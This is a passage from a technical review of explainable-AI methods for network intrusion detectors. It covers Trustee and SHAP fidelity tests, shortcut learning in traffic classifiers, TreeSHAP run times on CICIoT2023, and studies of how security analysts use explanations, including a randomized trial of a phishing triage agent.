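| HorusEye | −1.365 | about 0 | −0.956 | −0.018 |

Trustee imitated Kitsune reasonably well but failed on HorusEye and HELAD. The full tree it built for HELAD on the Mirai data had 26,289 nodes and did no better than a constant. On the same data, the pruned trees for HorusEye and ENIDrift had only one node, so they contained no rules and returned the same score for every packet. Kumar and Thing suspect that HorusEye's modified autoencoder is too complex for a tree to copy, and they recommend simpler designs to developers who want explainable detectors.

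Fidelity also depends on the records used. Jacobs and colleagues had tested Kitsune on the same Mirai recording and reported 0.99 for the full tree and 0.94 with $k = 3$, whereas Kumar and Thing got 0.697. Jacobs and colleagues used a subset with equal numbers of benign and anomalous packets, which may account for some of the gap. Their tree relied on packet counts, while Kumar and Thing's relied mainly on correlations between packet sizes, with a packet count ranked third.

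The Mirai recording has a known fault that allows an independent check. The infected devices flood the network with ARP requests, which ask which device holds a given address, and traffic reaches about six times its normal rate. Real infections are unlikely to be so conspicuous. Jacobs and colleagues spread the requests out to keep the rate below limits of 10 to 90 packets per second, and Kitsune's error fell to the level of benign traffic. Kumar and Thing ran the same test on the other three detectors.

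| Detector | Top features in Trustee's tree | Top features from SHAP | Effect of the slower attack on the anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | Packet-size correlations, packet count | Packet counts | Fell to benign levels |
| HorusEye | Packet sizes | Packet sizes | Fell, but less than Kitsune's |
| ENIDrift | Two components of an abstract vector | Other components of that vector | No clear pattern |
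| HELAD | Packet counts, packet sizes | SHAP did not finish | Hardly changed |

For Kitsune, SHAP's top three features were all packet counts, and slowing the attack confirmed that volume mattered. SHAP was at least as informative as Trustee on this fault, even though Jacobs and colleagues had considered it unsuitable for finding such faults. HorusEye's results are also consistent, since both tools identified packet sizes as important and slowing the attack had less effect. HELAD's tree was misleading because it put a packet count first, but reducing the packet rate made little difference to HELAD's score. The tree's fidelity of 0 had already indicated that it was unreliable.

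ENIDrift converts packets into vectors of 200 numbers that have no individual meaning. Learning that it relies on components 44 and 9 doesn't help an engineer find a fault, however faithful the explanation is.

Kumar and Thing attribute the sensitivity to packet rate partly to training data with too much attack traffic. That explanation doesn't apply to Kitsune, which trains only on the benign first 50 minutes of the recording. Instead, the exaggerated flood mainly makes Kitsune perform better in tests than it would against a quieter attack.

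They also measured how much the tools agree. For each of three branches of the tree, they took the records that follow the branch and calculated what share of its features SHAP also ranked among its top features. The average was 0.381 for HorusEye, 0.167 for Kitsune and 0 for ENIDrift. They conclude that the tools agree on HorusEye and conflict on the other two.

This conclusion is doubtful. Kumar and Thing report three separate scores for Kitsune, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, which average 0.367, almost the same as HorusEye's 0.381. Even a score of 0.381 means that SHAP left out more than 60% of the tree's features. HorusEye also had the best agreement, but its tree failed to imitate the detector, so agreement with that tree is weak evidence about SHAP.

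### When experts reward the wrong explainer

As with the newsgroup classifier, a faithful explanation of a shortcut can look senseless. Suppose an expert compares two explanations of a port scan alert from nPrintML. One attributes the alert to a missing second packet, and the other to the many ports the scanner contacted. The expert will probably prefer the explanation about ports, but nPrintML receives only one connection at a time and cannot count ports. Scoring explainers by such preferences would reward the one that is wrong about the detector.

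Some comparisons treat expert approval as evidence that an explainer works well. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* reports that the features the explainers ranked highly closely matched those that security analysts considered essential, and treats this as validation of the explainers. Without other evidence that the detector used those features, the match may show only that the explainers produce lists that analysts like.

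Experts can also approve of a detector that doesn't work. Most would accept a Heartbleed rule about long server replies, yet the forest behind it missed all 1,000 new attacks. A sensible feature list therefore doesn't show that a detector is sound. Experts are more useful for suggesting what to test. Someone who knows how routers change the time-to-live field can recognise that a rule based on it is suspicious, then change the field and measure the effect.

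### What a good imitation can miss

A tree can match all of a classifier's decisions on a dataset and still be wrong about why the classifier made them. Jacobs and colleagues found this with a neural network that detects whether traffic passes through a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts a user's connection and routes it through another server. The network reads the first 784 bytes of a recorded session. Trustee produced a tree with three rules, each testing a single byte, that reproduced every decision on the test data.

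The three bytes worked because of a fault in the recordings. All ordinary sessions began with an Ethernet header, but about 90% of the VPN sessions did not, so the same position held different information in the two classes. Byte 49 was the protocol number in most VPN sessions and part of a machine's hardware address in the others.

To test the tree, Jacobs and colleagues replaced the three bytes in the VPN sessions with values from ordinary ones. According to the tree, the network should have misclassified every VPN session. Its F1 score did not change, so they altered longer stretches:

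| Altered bytes | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

The network evidently had several ways to tell the classes apart, and the tree used one that gave the same answers on the original data. An evaluator who measures fidelity only on that data can't distinguish between them. Comparing the tree with the classifier on altered sessions as well would have revealed the mismatch. As in other removal tests without retraining, unfamiliar inputs may explain part of the large falls in the last rows.

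Finding one shortcut also doesn't rule out others. Jacobs and colleagues repeatedly removed prominent features from nPrintML's data, including the time-to-live bits, and retrained the system until only the bits of one optional TCP field remained. The system still reached an F1 score of 0.990. Each retrained system is a new classifier, so this shows how many shortcuts the dataset contains, not how many the original system used. Jacobs and colleagues accept that finding a shortcut proves a classifier untrustworthy, but that failing to find one doesn't show whether it can be trusted.

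Pruning can also remove a shortcut that affects only a rare attack, because Trustee keeps the branches with the most records. Heartbleed appeared in the top three branches because the researchers had first made it as common as every other class.

Neither Jacobs and colleagues nor Kumar and Thing knew in advance how many shortcuts a detector had, so they couldn't calculate what share of them each tool found. An evaluator could calculate this by planting shortcuts. For example, the evaluator could train 20 detectors and, for ten of them, set the time-to-live field to 57 in every training record of one attack. Changing the field in test records would confirm which of the ten had learned to depend on it. The evaluator would then run each explainer on all 20 detectors and count how often it flagged the field. The clean detectors are necessary because an explainer that always flagged the field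 would otherwise get a perfect score. The score would apply mainly to simple shortcuts like this one, because in real datasets several features often carry the same clue, as in the VPN recordings, and an explainer may find only one of them.

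## The cost of explaining every alert

An engineer checking a classifier for shortcuts can work from a sample of explanations, but a security team that explains every alert must compute explanations as fast as alerts arrive. In Warnecke and colleagues' malware study, run times ranged from microseconds to minutes per input, depending mostly on the explainer. *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, an August 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Abdurrahman Tolay, compares run times for one explainer, TreeSHAP, across three tree-based detectors of similar accuracy. The slowest detector to explain took 476 times as long as the fastest.

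### Duplicate records in CICIoT2023

Tolay used CICIoT2023, a dataset of traffic from 105 connected devices with 33 types of attack. It has 46.8 million rows and 39 features, and he prepared it in five steps:

1. He removed 1,040 rows with missing or infinite values.
2. He computed a hash for each remaining row, a short code that is the same for any two rows with identical features. Of the valid rows, 54.8% were extra copies of another row.
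3. He discarded every hash that appeared with more than one label. There were 533,528 of these, including 905 that the dataset labelled both benign and attack.
4. He kept one copy of each remaining row, which left 20.6 million.
5. He used the hash to assign each row to training (70%), validation (15%) or testing (15%).

No test record therefore has an exact copy in the training data. A random split of the original rows would have left copies of many test records there, and a classifier could have labelled those records correctly by memorising them. A removal test on such records would measure which features the classifier needs to match a memorised row, and these may differ from the features it uses on new traffic. Duplicates also distort averages, because if a test sample contains 1,000 copies of one flood record, the explanation for that record counts 1,000 times.

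Almost all the discarded rows were attacks. Less than 1% of benign rows were discarded, compared with more than half of attack rows, probably because floods repeat the same traffic. Near-copies remain because two flood records that differ by one byte have different hashes, so Tolay claims only that his split prevents exact overlap.

The cleaned data may still contain a shortcut. XGBoost's built-in importance score, which reflects how useful each feature was during training, was concentrated on a column called Number. Its median is 10 for benign records and 100 for attacks, round figures that may come from how the records were assembled. Tolay does not settle whether the column reveals the label. When he retrained XGBoost without it, the F1 score fell by less than 0.0001. Other columns can therefore replace Number, though the original detector may still have relied on it.

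### Explanation time by classifier

Tolay trained the three detectors on the same five million records and timed TreeSHAP on 5,000 test records, half benign and half attacks. The detection rates below come from a larger test set with the same split.

| | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of trees | 1 | 150 | 300 |
| Maximum depth | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Attacks detected | 97.2% | 96.9% | 97.2% |
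| Benign records wrongly flagged | 0.97% | 0.23% | 0.46% |
| Time to explain 5,000 records | 5.643 s | 700.759 s | 1.471 s |
| Time per record | 0.0011 s | 0.14 s | 0.0003 s |
| Explanations per hour | 3.2 million | 26,000 | 12 million |

Each 5,000-record time is a single measurement. XGBoost's hourly figure also depends on processing records in large batches. Explaining one record at a time took 0.0033 seconds per record for XGBoost and 0.126 seconds for the forest, so a team that explains alerts individually would find XGBoost about 38 times faster, rather than 476 times.

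The forest has half as many trees as XGBoost, but they can be 20 levels deep instead of 8. TreeSHAP's computing time grows with the square of the depth, so the extra depth multiplies the time per tree by about six. Together, these two factors would make the forest take only about three times as long to explain. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the number of leaves, which also affects computing time. A tree of depth 8 has at most 256 leaves, whereas a tree of depth 20 can have many thousands. Each of the forest's trees takes up about 50 times as much disk space as one of XGBoost's, which suggests a similar difference in tree size, although the file formats differ. XGBoost can use small trees because it trains them in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it.

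Software also contributes to the gap. According to the documentation for *FastTreeSHAP*, a faster implementation of the algorithm, the standard SHAP package runs TreeSHAP on one processor core for forests built with scikit-learn, the library Tolay used, but on all cores for XGBoost. In its benchmark, which explained 10,000 records for classifiers with 500 trees of depth 8, the standard package took 318 seconds for the forest and 17 for XGBoost. FastTreeSHAP, using all eight cores for both, took 44 and 12 seconds, so most of the original gap came from the software. This benchmark predates the version of SHAP that Tolay used. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) describe changes to the compiled code in that version but do not make clear whether forests now run in parallel.

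According to its documentation, SHAP attributes the probabilities of both classes for a scikit-learn forest, but only a single number, the log-odds, for XGBoost. In a two-class detector, the forest's second set of attributions is just the first with the signs reversed.

Several algorithms speed up exact explanations, though not all of them suit deep trees. Yang (2021), in *Fast TreeSHAP*, calculates in advance everything that depends only on the tree, then looks it up for each record. This saves time for more than $2^{D+1}/D$ records, where $D$ is the tree's depth. The threshold is 205 records at depth 10 but about 105,000 at depth 20, and memory use also grows with $2^D$. Yang considers the method practical up to about depth 16 on an ordinary laptop, which rules out a forest as deep as Tolay's. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces the growth in running time from the square of the depth to the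 depth itself. Mitchell, Frank and Holmes (2020), in *GPUTreeShap*, moved the calculation to a graphics processor and made it up to 19 times faster than on two 20-core processors.

A team could also choose a simpler detector. *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* (2024) reports that decision trees, which need little computation, classify the attacks in existing datasets successfully. Tolay's single tree detected as many attacks as XGBoost, but it wrongly flagged four times as many benign records as the forest. With a million benign records a day, the tree would raise about 9,700 false alarms instead of 2,300. At two minutes each, the extra alarms would take analysts almost 250 hours a day, far longer than a computer would need to explain the forest's alerts.

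Even the slow forest can keep up with a modest number of alerts. In the earlier example of a network with a million flow records and 10,100 alerts a day, explaining the alerts would take about 24 minutes with the forest and three seconds with XGBoost. Explaining all million records would take the forest 39 hours, so it would fall further behind every day. A flood could cause the same problem by triggering more than 26,000 alerts in an hour. These estimates assume Tolay's computer, which had a 10-core processor and 32 gigabytes of memory. He did not time the detectors on the small gateways that often connect devices to a network.

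The ranking also applies only to TreeSHAP. LIME and KernelSHAP query the classifier repeatedly, so their running time depends more on how fast it makes predictions. The forest took about six times as long as XGBoost to classify 5,000 records, but both finished in 0.03 seconds or less.

### Stability under small input changes

Since TreeSHAP gives identical results in repeated runs, Tolay made small changes to 50 benign and 50 attack records and compared the explanations before and after. He changed nine continuous features, including the packet rate and the average size, on a scale of 1% of each feature's interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of its values). A changed record counted only if its predicted class stayed the same and its predicted attack probability moved by no more than 0.05. Without this condition, the test would penalise an explainer for correctly reflecting a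 change in the detector's output.

He generated ten changed versions of each record and used up to five that met the condition. The results are averages over the original records:

| Classifier | Top-five Jaccard overlap | Rank correlation | Change in attributions, benign | Change in attributions, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.885 | 0.985 | 0.048 | 0.144 |
| Decision tree | 0.866 | 0.981 | 0.046 | 0.279 |
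| XGBoost | 0.783 | 0.961 | 0.135 | 0.242 |

The change in attributions is a normalised total, where 0 means no change. Two top-five lists that share four features have a Jaccard overlap of 0.67, and two random lists would average about 0.08. All three detectors' explanations were therefore fairly stable, but XGBoost's top five changed more often. The 95% confidence interval for its Jaccard overlap, 0.763 to 0.804, is below those of the other two detectors, whose intervals overlap each other. Doubling the size of the changes lowered the Jaccard overlap to 0.859 for the forest, 0.822 for the decision tree and 0.749 for XGBoost. For all three detectors, attributions changed more for attacks than for benign records, which matters because analysts mostly read explanations of records flagged as attacks.

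XGBoost's lower scores may partly reflect the units of its attributions. Tolay limited the change in probability, but TreeSHAP explains XGBoost's output in log-odds. A change in probability from 0.95 to 0.9999 is within his limit, yet it raises the log-odds from 2.9 to 9.2, and the total of the attributions rises by the same amount. The forest's attributions add up to a probability, so the same change would raise their total by only about 0.05.

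High stability can also mean that the change did not affect the detector. A tree only checks whether each value is above or below a threshold, so the explanation stays exactly the same if no value crosses one. Some changed records may be impossible. The nine features include both the standard deviation and the variance, but the restrictions Tolay lists only keep values non-negative and within their usual range. They do not keep the standard deviation and variance consistent with each other. Tolay acknowledges that the changes do not fully simulate real traffic.

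### Choosing which records to explain

Selective explanation saves time by running the explainer on only some records, without changing the detector's decisions. On a test set with equal numbers of benign and attack records, explaining only alerts skipped about 51% of the explanations, but it covered none of the missed attacks because a missed attack never raises an alert. Tolay also tried explaining only uncertain cases, with an attack probability between 0.4 and 0.6. This skipped over 99.5% of the explanations but covered almost no attacks. Explaining both alerts and uncertain cases covered only a few of the missed attacks, since the detectors had confidently labelled many of them benign.

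His preferred policy explains every alert and also any record labelled benign whose attack probability exceeds a low threshold. To set the threshold, he collected the attacks that the detector had missed in the validation data and found the probability that 90% or 95% of them exceeded. For 95%, the threshold was 0.0065 for XGBoost and 0.0106 for the forest. The policy gave the following results on the balanced test set:

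| Classifier | Missed attacks explained (90% target) | Computing time saved | Missed attacks explained (95% target) | Computing time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 90.2% | 28.4% | 96.2% | 15.2% |
| Random forest | 90.2% | 31.2% | 95.1% | 22.6% |
| XGBoost | 89.9% | 32.2% | 94.9% | 23.5% |

The savings depend on how common attacks are, because the policy can only skip records that the detector labels benign. If $q$ is the share of attacks in the traffic, $b$ the share of benign records it skips and $a$ the share of attacks it skips, the saving is

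$$s = (1-q)\,b + q\,a$$

For XGBoost at the 90% target, Tolay's figures imply that $b$ is about 0.64 and $a$ about 0.003. Attacks make up 94.7% of the full test set, so the formula gives a saving of 3.7%, which matches his result. The saving for the forest on the same set was 3.6%. He estimates that explaining every record would take 120 hours with the forest, so the policy would save about four hours, whereas switching to XGBoost would reduce the total to about 15 minutes.

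Most networks have far fewer attacks than either test set. If 100 of a million records were attacks and the benign traffic resembled Tolay's, the same formula would give a saving of 64%. But XGBoost would miss about three of the 100 attacks, and the policy would require explaining about 354,000 records labelled benign to cover two or three of those missed attacks.

No other group has yet confirmed these results. Tolay worked alone, trained each detector once and used a single dataset. He cautions against reading much into small differences in detection performance. The thresholds may be especially hard to transfer because they depend on the probabilities a particular detector gives to the attacks it misses. A new type of attack could score below every threshold.

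Tolay also counts a missed attack as covered once the explainer has run on it, whether or not anyone reads the result. The explanation shows why the classifier labeled the traffic benign, but doesn't flag the label as an error. An analyst would still have to find the two or three attacks among 354,000 such explanations. Tolay ran no study with people and offers no evidence that anyone could do this.

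## What security analysts gain from explanations

When an alert arrives, an analyst has to decide whether it is real and what to do about it. *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, by Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, outlines this work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems. Software collects alerts from intrusion detectors and vulnerability scanners, groups related ones and ranks them by priority. Analysts then review the results, confirm which alerts are real attacks and deal with the damage.

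An explanation helps if analysts make more correct decisions or reach them faster. It should also make them less willing to accept an alert when the classifier is wrong. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of correct decisions. In the earlier example, where 99 of 10,100 daily alerts were real attacks, an analyst who dismissed every alert would be right 99% of the time and miss every attack. A study therefore needs to count separately the attacks analysts catch and the false alarms they dismiss.

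Trust is hard to measure. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), a controlled study of four explanation styles for alert triage, measured trust with a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. It also recorded accuracy, time and how often participants changed their first judgement after reading an explanation. A high trust score is good only if the recommendations are reliable, and participants can change a correct judgement to a wrong one. It is more informative to compare how often analysts accept correct verdicts with how often they accept wrong ones.

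### PROVEX and the missing analysts

Explanations can do well on faithfulness tests even when no one knows whether they help analysts. *PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) adds explanations to KAIROS, a detector that turns a computer's audit log into a graph. The nodes are processes, files and network addresses, and each edge is an event, such as a process writing to a file. KAIROS predicts the type of each event from what came before and treats a poor prediction as a sign of an anomaly. It raises an alert when enough anomalies accumulate around the same processes or files.

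The test case was a recorded attack in which a web server started a command shell, which then sent data to an outside address. GNNExplainer, one of three explainers in PROVEX, selects the edges that most influenced the score of a single event. Removing the selected edges lowered the detector's output by 0.82 (comprehensiveness), while keeping only those edges lowered it by 0.15 (sufficiency). An output of 0.95 would therefore drop to 0.13 without the selected edges but only to 0.80 with them alone. The selected edges account for most of the output and nearly reproduce it on their own.

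However, the paper's definitions are inconsistent. Dhanuka and Rastogi treat low sufficiency as good in their results but high sufficiency as good in their description of the method, and their sample output has a sufficiency of 0.81. They also call the detector's output a probability in one place and an anomaly score in another. The output is unlikely to be the probability that KAIROS gives to the event's actual type, because that probability is already low for an anomalous event and could not fall by 0.82.

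A simpler test is easier to interpret. Dhanuka and Rastogi removed single edges that GraphMask, another of the explainers, had ranked high or low, and ran the detector again:

| Removed edge | Importance | Change in anomaly score | Alert remains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server starts a shell | 0.85 | −78% | No |
| Shell accesses a library file in a temporary folder | 0.79 | −52% | No |
| Shell contacts an outside address | 0.72 | −41% | No |
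| Remote-login service accesses a log | 0.12 | −3% | Yes |
| Task scheduler accesses a temporary folder | 0.08 | −1% | Yes |

This is good evidence of faithfulness for one attack on one machine, although a comparison with randomly chosen edges would make it stronger. We still don't know whether the explanations helped analysts make better decisions. Dhanuka and Rastogi ran no formal user study, and they acknowledge that they base their claims about usability on intuition and limited feedback. They also have not finished building the dashboard that would show analysts the explanations.

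In one example, KAIROS flagged harmless but unusual maintenance events in the period after an attack, and the explanations correctly highlighted those events. A removal test could give such an explanation the same high score as one for a real attack. An analyst reading it might realise that the detector had flagged harmless maintenance, or might take the highlighted events as proof of an intrusion. Removal tests can't predict which conclusion the analyst will reach.

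### What practitioners ask for

Mink and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners for about an hour each, in a study published in 2023. Seven were managers, three engineers, three researchers, two developers, two analysts and one a penetration tester, who attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The interviewers described four kinds of explanation and asked whether and how each might help. The table gives the number of participants in each category:

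| Explanation | Would be helpful | Had met it before | For checking the classifier | For understanding the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | 15 | 3 | 7 | 5 (joint count with history) |
| Highlighted history of the file or connection | 16 | 4 | 2 | 5 (joint count with features) |
| Similar examples | 16 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Prediction confidence | 14 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

Most participants liked the idea of highlighted features, but only three had seen them in a security tool, so the others were judging a description. The study's example was also much easier to use than a typical LIME or SHAP list. It explained that a file was classified as malicious because it contacted known command-and-control servers, which attackers use to direct infected machines. An analyst would understand this immediately and could investigate the server. A list headed by the variance of packet length gives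 them nothing comparable to investigate, so the approval in these interviews may not extend to such lists.

Ten participants wanted explanations so they could check whether the classifier was right, and nine so they could understand the attack. Mink and colleagues argue that researchers have focused on the first need and neglected the second. One manager compared machine-learning alerts to a car's check-engine light, which indicates a fault but not what to do about it. The manager wanted to know which addresses and ports to block to stop an intruder from moving to other machines. Other participants asked for a timeline connecting related events, or a record of how colleagues had handled similar alerts.

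These requests sometimes conflicted. One manager saw limited value in suggested actions because the team already had approved playbooks for responding to attacks. Another would use confidence scores to send every verdict below 70% to a person, but a researcher said a figure like 72% makes security staff nervous because they want a definite answer. Several participants also worried about harm. An engineer said a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm, and an analyst suggested warning users that the classifier can be wrong.

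### LIME and SHAP alarms in an Oslo thesis

In the University of Oslo thesis *A user-centric approach to explainable AI in a security operation center environment*, Eriksson (2022) interviewed ten practitioners from one Norwegian SOC environment and showed them actual LIME and SHAP output. Most had considerable experience in security but little in AI, and the median interviewee spent about 10% of working time analysing alarms.

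Each interviewee compared two alarms about the same reconnaissance attack, in which an intruder scans a network for openings. One alarm came from a signature, a hand-written rule that matches known attack traffic. The other came from a neural network and listed the three features that SHAP ranked highest, with a similar list for LIME. It also had a short text summary and a table of how often each feature value occurs in normal and attack traffic.

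A large majority of the ten interviewees found LIME and SHAP useful, and all of them liked the text summary. One said the explainers highlighted values that would otherwise have gone unchecked, and that starting with the most important ones saved time. The SHAP values themselves were less helpful. The top three were 0.18, 0.14 and 0.09, and one interviewee objected that an analyst would have little idea whether 0.18 is high or low. The alarm gave the total for all features as 8.2. If that is correct, the three displayed features made up only 5% of it.

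The text summary mixed information about the network and its training data. SHAP selected the features, but the percentages beside them came from counting training records. In the thesis's sample text, the top feature is the absence of a rare protocol, listed as true of 99% of normal traffic and 100% of attacks. Such percentages can't help an analyst tell an attack from normal traffic. The interview version seems to have been more informative, since it showed that no legitimate traffic in the data had used the protocol named in the alarm.

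The interviewees then rated both alarms low, medium or high on three questions. They gave the alarms similar ratings for ease of interpretation and for how much they shortened the analysis, but rated the neural network's alarm as requiring somewhat more knowledge. Eriksson concludes that LIME and SHAP made alarms easier to interpret and possibly quicker to analyse. The ratings only weakly support this, because he compared the explained alarm with a signature alarm rather than with the same alarm without its explanation. He also didn't record the interviewees' decisions or measure how long they took.

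People's expectations in an interview can differ from their performance. Eriksson's interviewees expected analysts to easily grasp the difference between an anomaly and an attack. He points out that an earlier study, which watched analysts use a real tool, found that they struggled with this distinction.

### Experiments that recorded decisions

Few studies have measured what analysts do with explanations. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) says that few experiments have tested how signals of trustworthiness affect analysts' decisions. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement* (2026), which applies SHAP to an intrusion detector, used self-reports from 15 participants and left measuring their actual reliance to future work. No published experiment seems to have had professional analysts judge the same alerts from the same intrusion classifier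 with and without LIME or SHAP.

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) comes fairly close to testing what security analysts gain from explanations, but its 13 participants were not security analysts. ContextBuddy is an assistant that suggests which groups of features to examine for a particular alert. Participants classified intrusion alerts under several conditions, including one that showed all the features and one that showed only those ContextBuddy had selected. The study used SHAP to present evidence for and against each type of attack, without recommending an answer.

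With ContextBuddy's help, participants' accuracy improved by 21.1% and their time per alert fell by 24%. These gains are substantial but may have come from having less to read. The two datasets have 83 and 47 usable features, and a beginner could easily be overwhelmed by that many. To measure SHAP's contribution, an experimenter would have to show all participants the same features and show the attributions to only some of them.

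Singh and colleagues also simulated analysts with software agents that accepted a suggestion whenever it raised the classifier's confidence. Accepting the suggestions improved overall performance but changed about 15 correct decisions to wrong ones. A person who trusts whichever answer the classifier is more confident in could make the same mistake.

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, ran a larger experiment with 167 professional analysts, although they judged suspicious emails and not network traffic. The agent is part of Microsoft's Security Copilot, and Bono works for Microsoft. He assigned the analysts at random to three groups, each of which judged queues of 25 emails:

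- The 52 analysts in the control group received the emails in random order and had no help from the agent.
- The 56 in the aware group received the emails that the agent considered malicious first. They saw its verdicts and could read a short written rationale for each.
- The 59 in the blind group received the emails in the same order as the aware group, but no one told them about the agent.

The agent had classified every email in the collection correctly, so Bono had to invent mistakes. Each queue included one harmless email that the agent had supposedly labeled malicious and one malicious email that it had supposedly labeled harmless. He told the aware group that the agent was correct about 80% of the time when it labeled an email malicious and 95% of the time when it labeled one harmless.

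The table shows how often the analysts' judgements matched the agent's. The control group never saw the agent's verdicts, so its figures show how often people reach the same verdicts unaided.

| Agent's verdict | Agent right: aware | Agent right: control | Agent wrong: aware | Agent wrong: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 88% | 82% | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | 86% | 65% | 46% | 17% |

For emails that the agent called malicious, the differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance. For those it called harmless, the aware group agreed with it more often, by 21 percentage points when it was right and 29 points when it was wrong. These analysts accepted harmless verdicts more readily without being any better at recognising mistaken ones. This is over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice that one would have rejected without help.

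The rates in the table imply that, in a queue of 25 emails, aware analysts would judge about 21 correctly, compared with 17 for the control group. Both groups would catch about 4.1 of the five malicious emails. The aware group's advantage comes entirely from raising fewer false alarms (about three instead of seven), which saves work but doesn't stop more attacks.

In Bono's main result, the agent helped analysts find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that analysts never see the emails it calls harmless. With less favourable assumptions about the agent's accuracy and the share of malicious emails, the factor falls to 3.1. Between 78% and 87% of the gain came from the shorter queue, and the rest from knowing about the agent, including its verdicts and rationales.

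He recommends letting the agent close the emails it considers harmless, partly because analysts who see its verdict tend to agree with it. Where a missed attack would do serious harm, the results also support asking analysts for an independent judgement before showing them the verdict. Control analysts, who did not see the verdict, caught 83% of the malicious emails that the agent had supposedly cleared, while aware analysts, who did see it, caught 54%.

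### Explanations written by language models

The aware group received the verdict and the rationale together, so the trial can't show whether the rationale helped or harmed. The verdict appeared on the main screen, but the rationale was in a separate text file that some analysts may never have opened. Another group that received only verdicts would have isolated the effect of the rationale.

Each rationale in this trial is a paragraph about the email. For example, one says that a fake DocuSign notification links to a domain that doesn't belong to the company. An analyst can check that claim by looking at the link, even if the agent reached its verdict some other way. The rationale can therefore be useful without being faithful, provided that its claims are true and the analyst checks them.

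Bono did not test whether the rationales matched the agent's actual reasons. They couldn't have matched for the malicious emails that the agent had supposedly cleared, because he replaced the agent's rationale with one that supported a harmless verdict and suited the email's content. He also made sure that no detail obviously contradicted the email. Aware analysts missed these emails in 46% of cases, but each wrong verdict came with a plausible defence. The agent's real mistakes might come with less convincing text and be easier to notice.

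Research outside security suggests that the text of explanations may itself contribute to over-reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people who read long explanations supporting an AI's answer tend to believe them if they sound plausible, without closely checking their accuracy or logic. It proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, to correct unjustified doubt without adding to unjustified confidence.

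When a language model turns feature attributions into prose, the explainer may misrepresent the classifier, and the language model may then misrepresent the explainer's output. Suppose SHAP ranks the destination port first and the packet count fifth for a flood alert. A language model trained on many descriptions of floods might still write that an unusually high packet count triggered the alert.

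Comparing the features named in the text with the SHAP ranking would expose the language model's error, but not an error by SHAP. To test the text against the classifier, an evaluator would need to run a removal test on the features the text names. Eriksson's summary was less prone to the language model's kind of error because it mostly restated values and percentages in fixed-form sentences.

### Whether a list of features is enough

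One position is that feature lists lack the context analysts need. A flow record describes a single connection, but an analyst also has to find out what the target machine does and what else has happened on it. One of Eriksson's interviewees called an alarm almost worthless without such context. Others wanted to know which services the machine runs, whether the outside address had appeared before and where in the network the sensor sits. If the classifier never receives this information, even a perfectly faithful attribution can't supply it.

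Bhusal and colleagues conclude from their expert interviews that existing explanation methods have very poor usability. They recommend bringing explanations closer to expert knowledge, which would make them easier to follow but could hide a detector's shortcuts.

The opposing view is that feature lists help people who know how to use them. A developer in the study by Mink and colleagues said a security expert and a machine-learning expert could review the highlighted features together and notice that a network was learning the wrong ones. Experienced analysts can also compare the list with their own reasoning and investigate when the two differ. Some participants expected to learn from the features, since a classifier may pick up patterns that people overlook.

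The case for developers is better supported than the case for experienced analysts, because developers can test what an explanation suggests by altering the traffic, as the researchers who found shortcuts did. The case for experienced analysts rests on interviews, and only two of the 18 people Mink and colleagues interviewed were analysts by job title. Years in the profession may also be the wrong measure of experience. In Bono's trial, analysts with less than a year's experience found 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails, probably because junior staff spend more of their time on reported phishing.

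A SOC could show the machine's role and recent history with every alert and provide feature attributions only on request, as participants in the interviews by Mink and colleagues suggested. This would reduce the risk of information overload and the number of explanations to compute. To find out whether the attributions improve decisions, the SOC would have to withhold them from a random share of requests and compare the resulting decisions with those made when the attributions were shown. Comparing alerts with and without a request wouldn't be enough, because analysts would probably ask about the harder ones.
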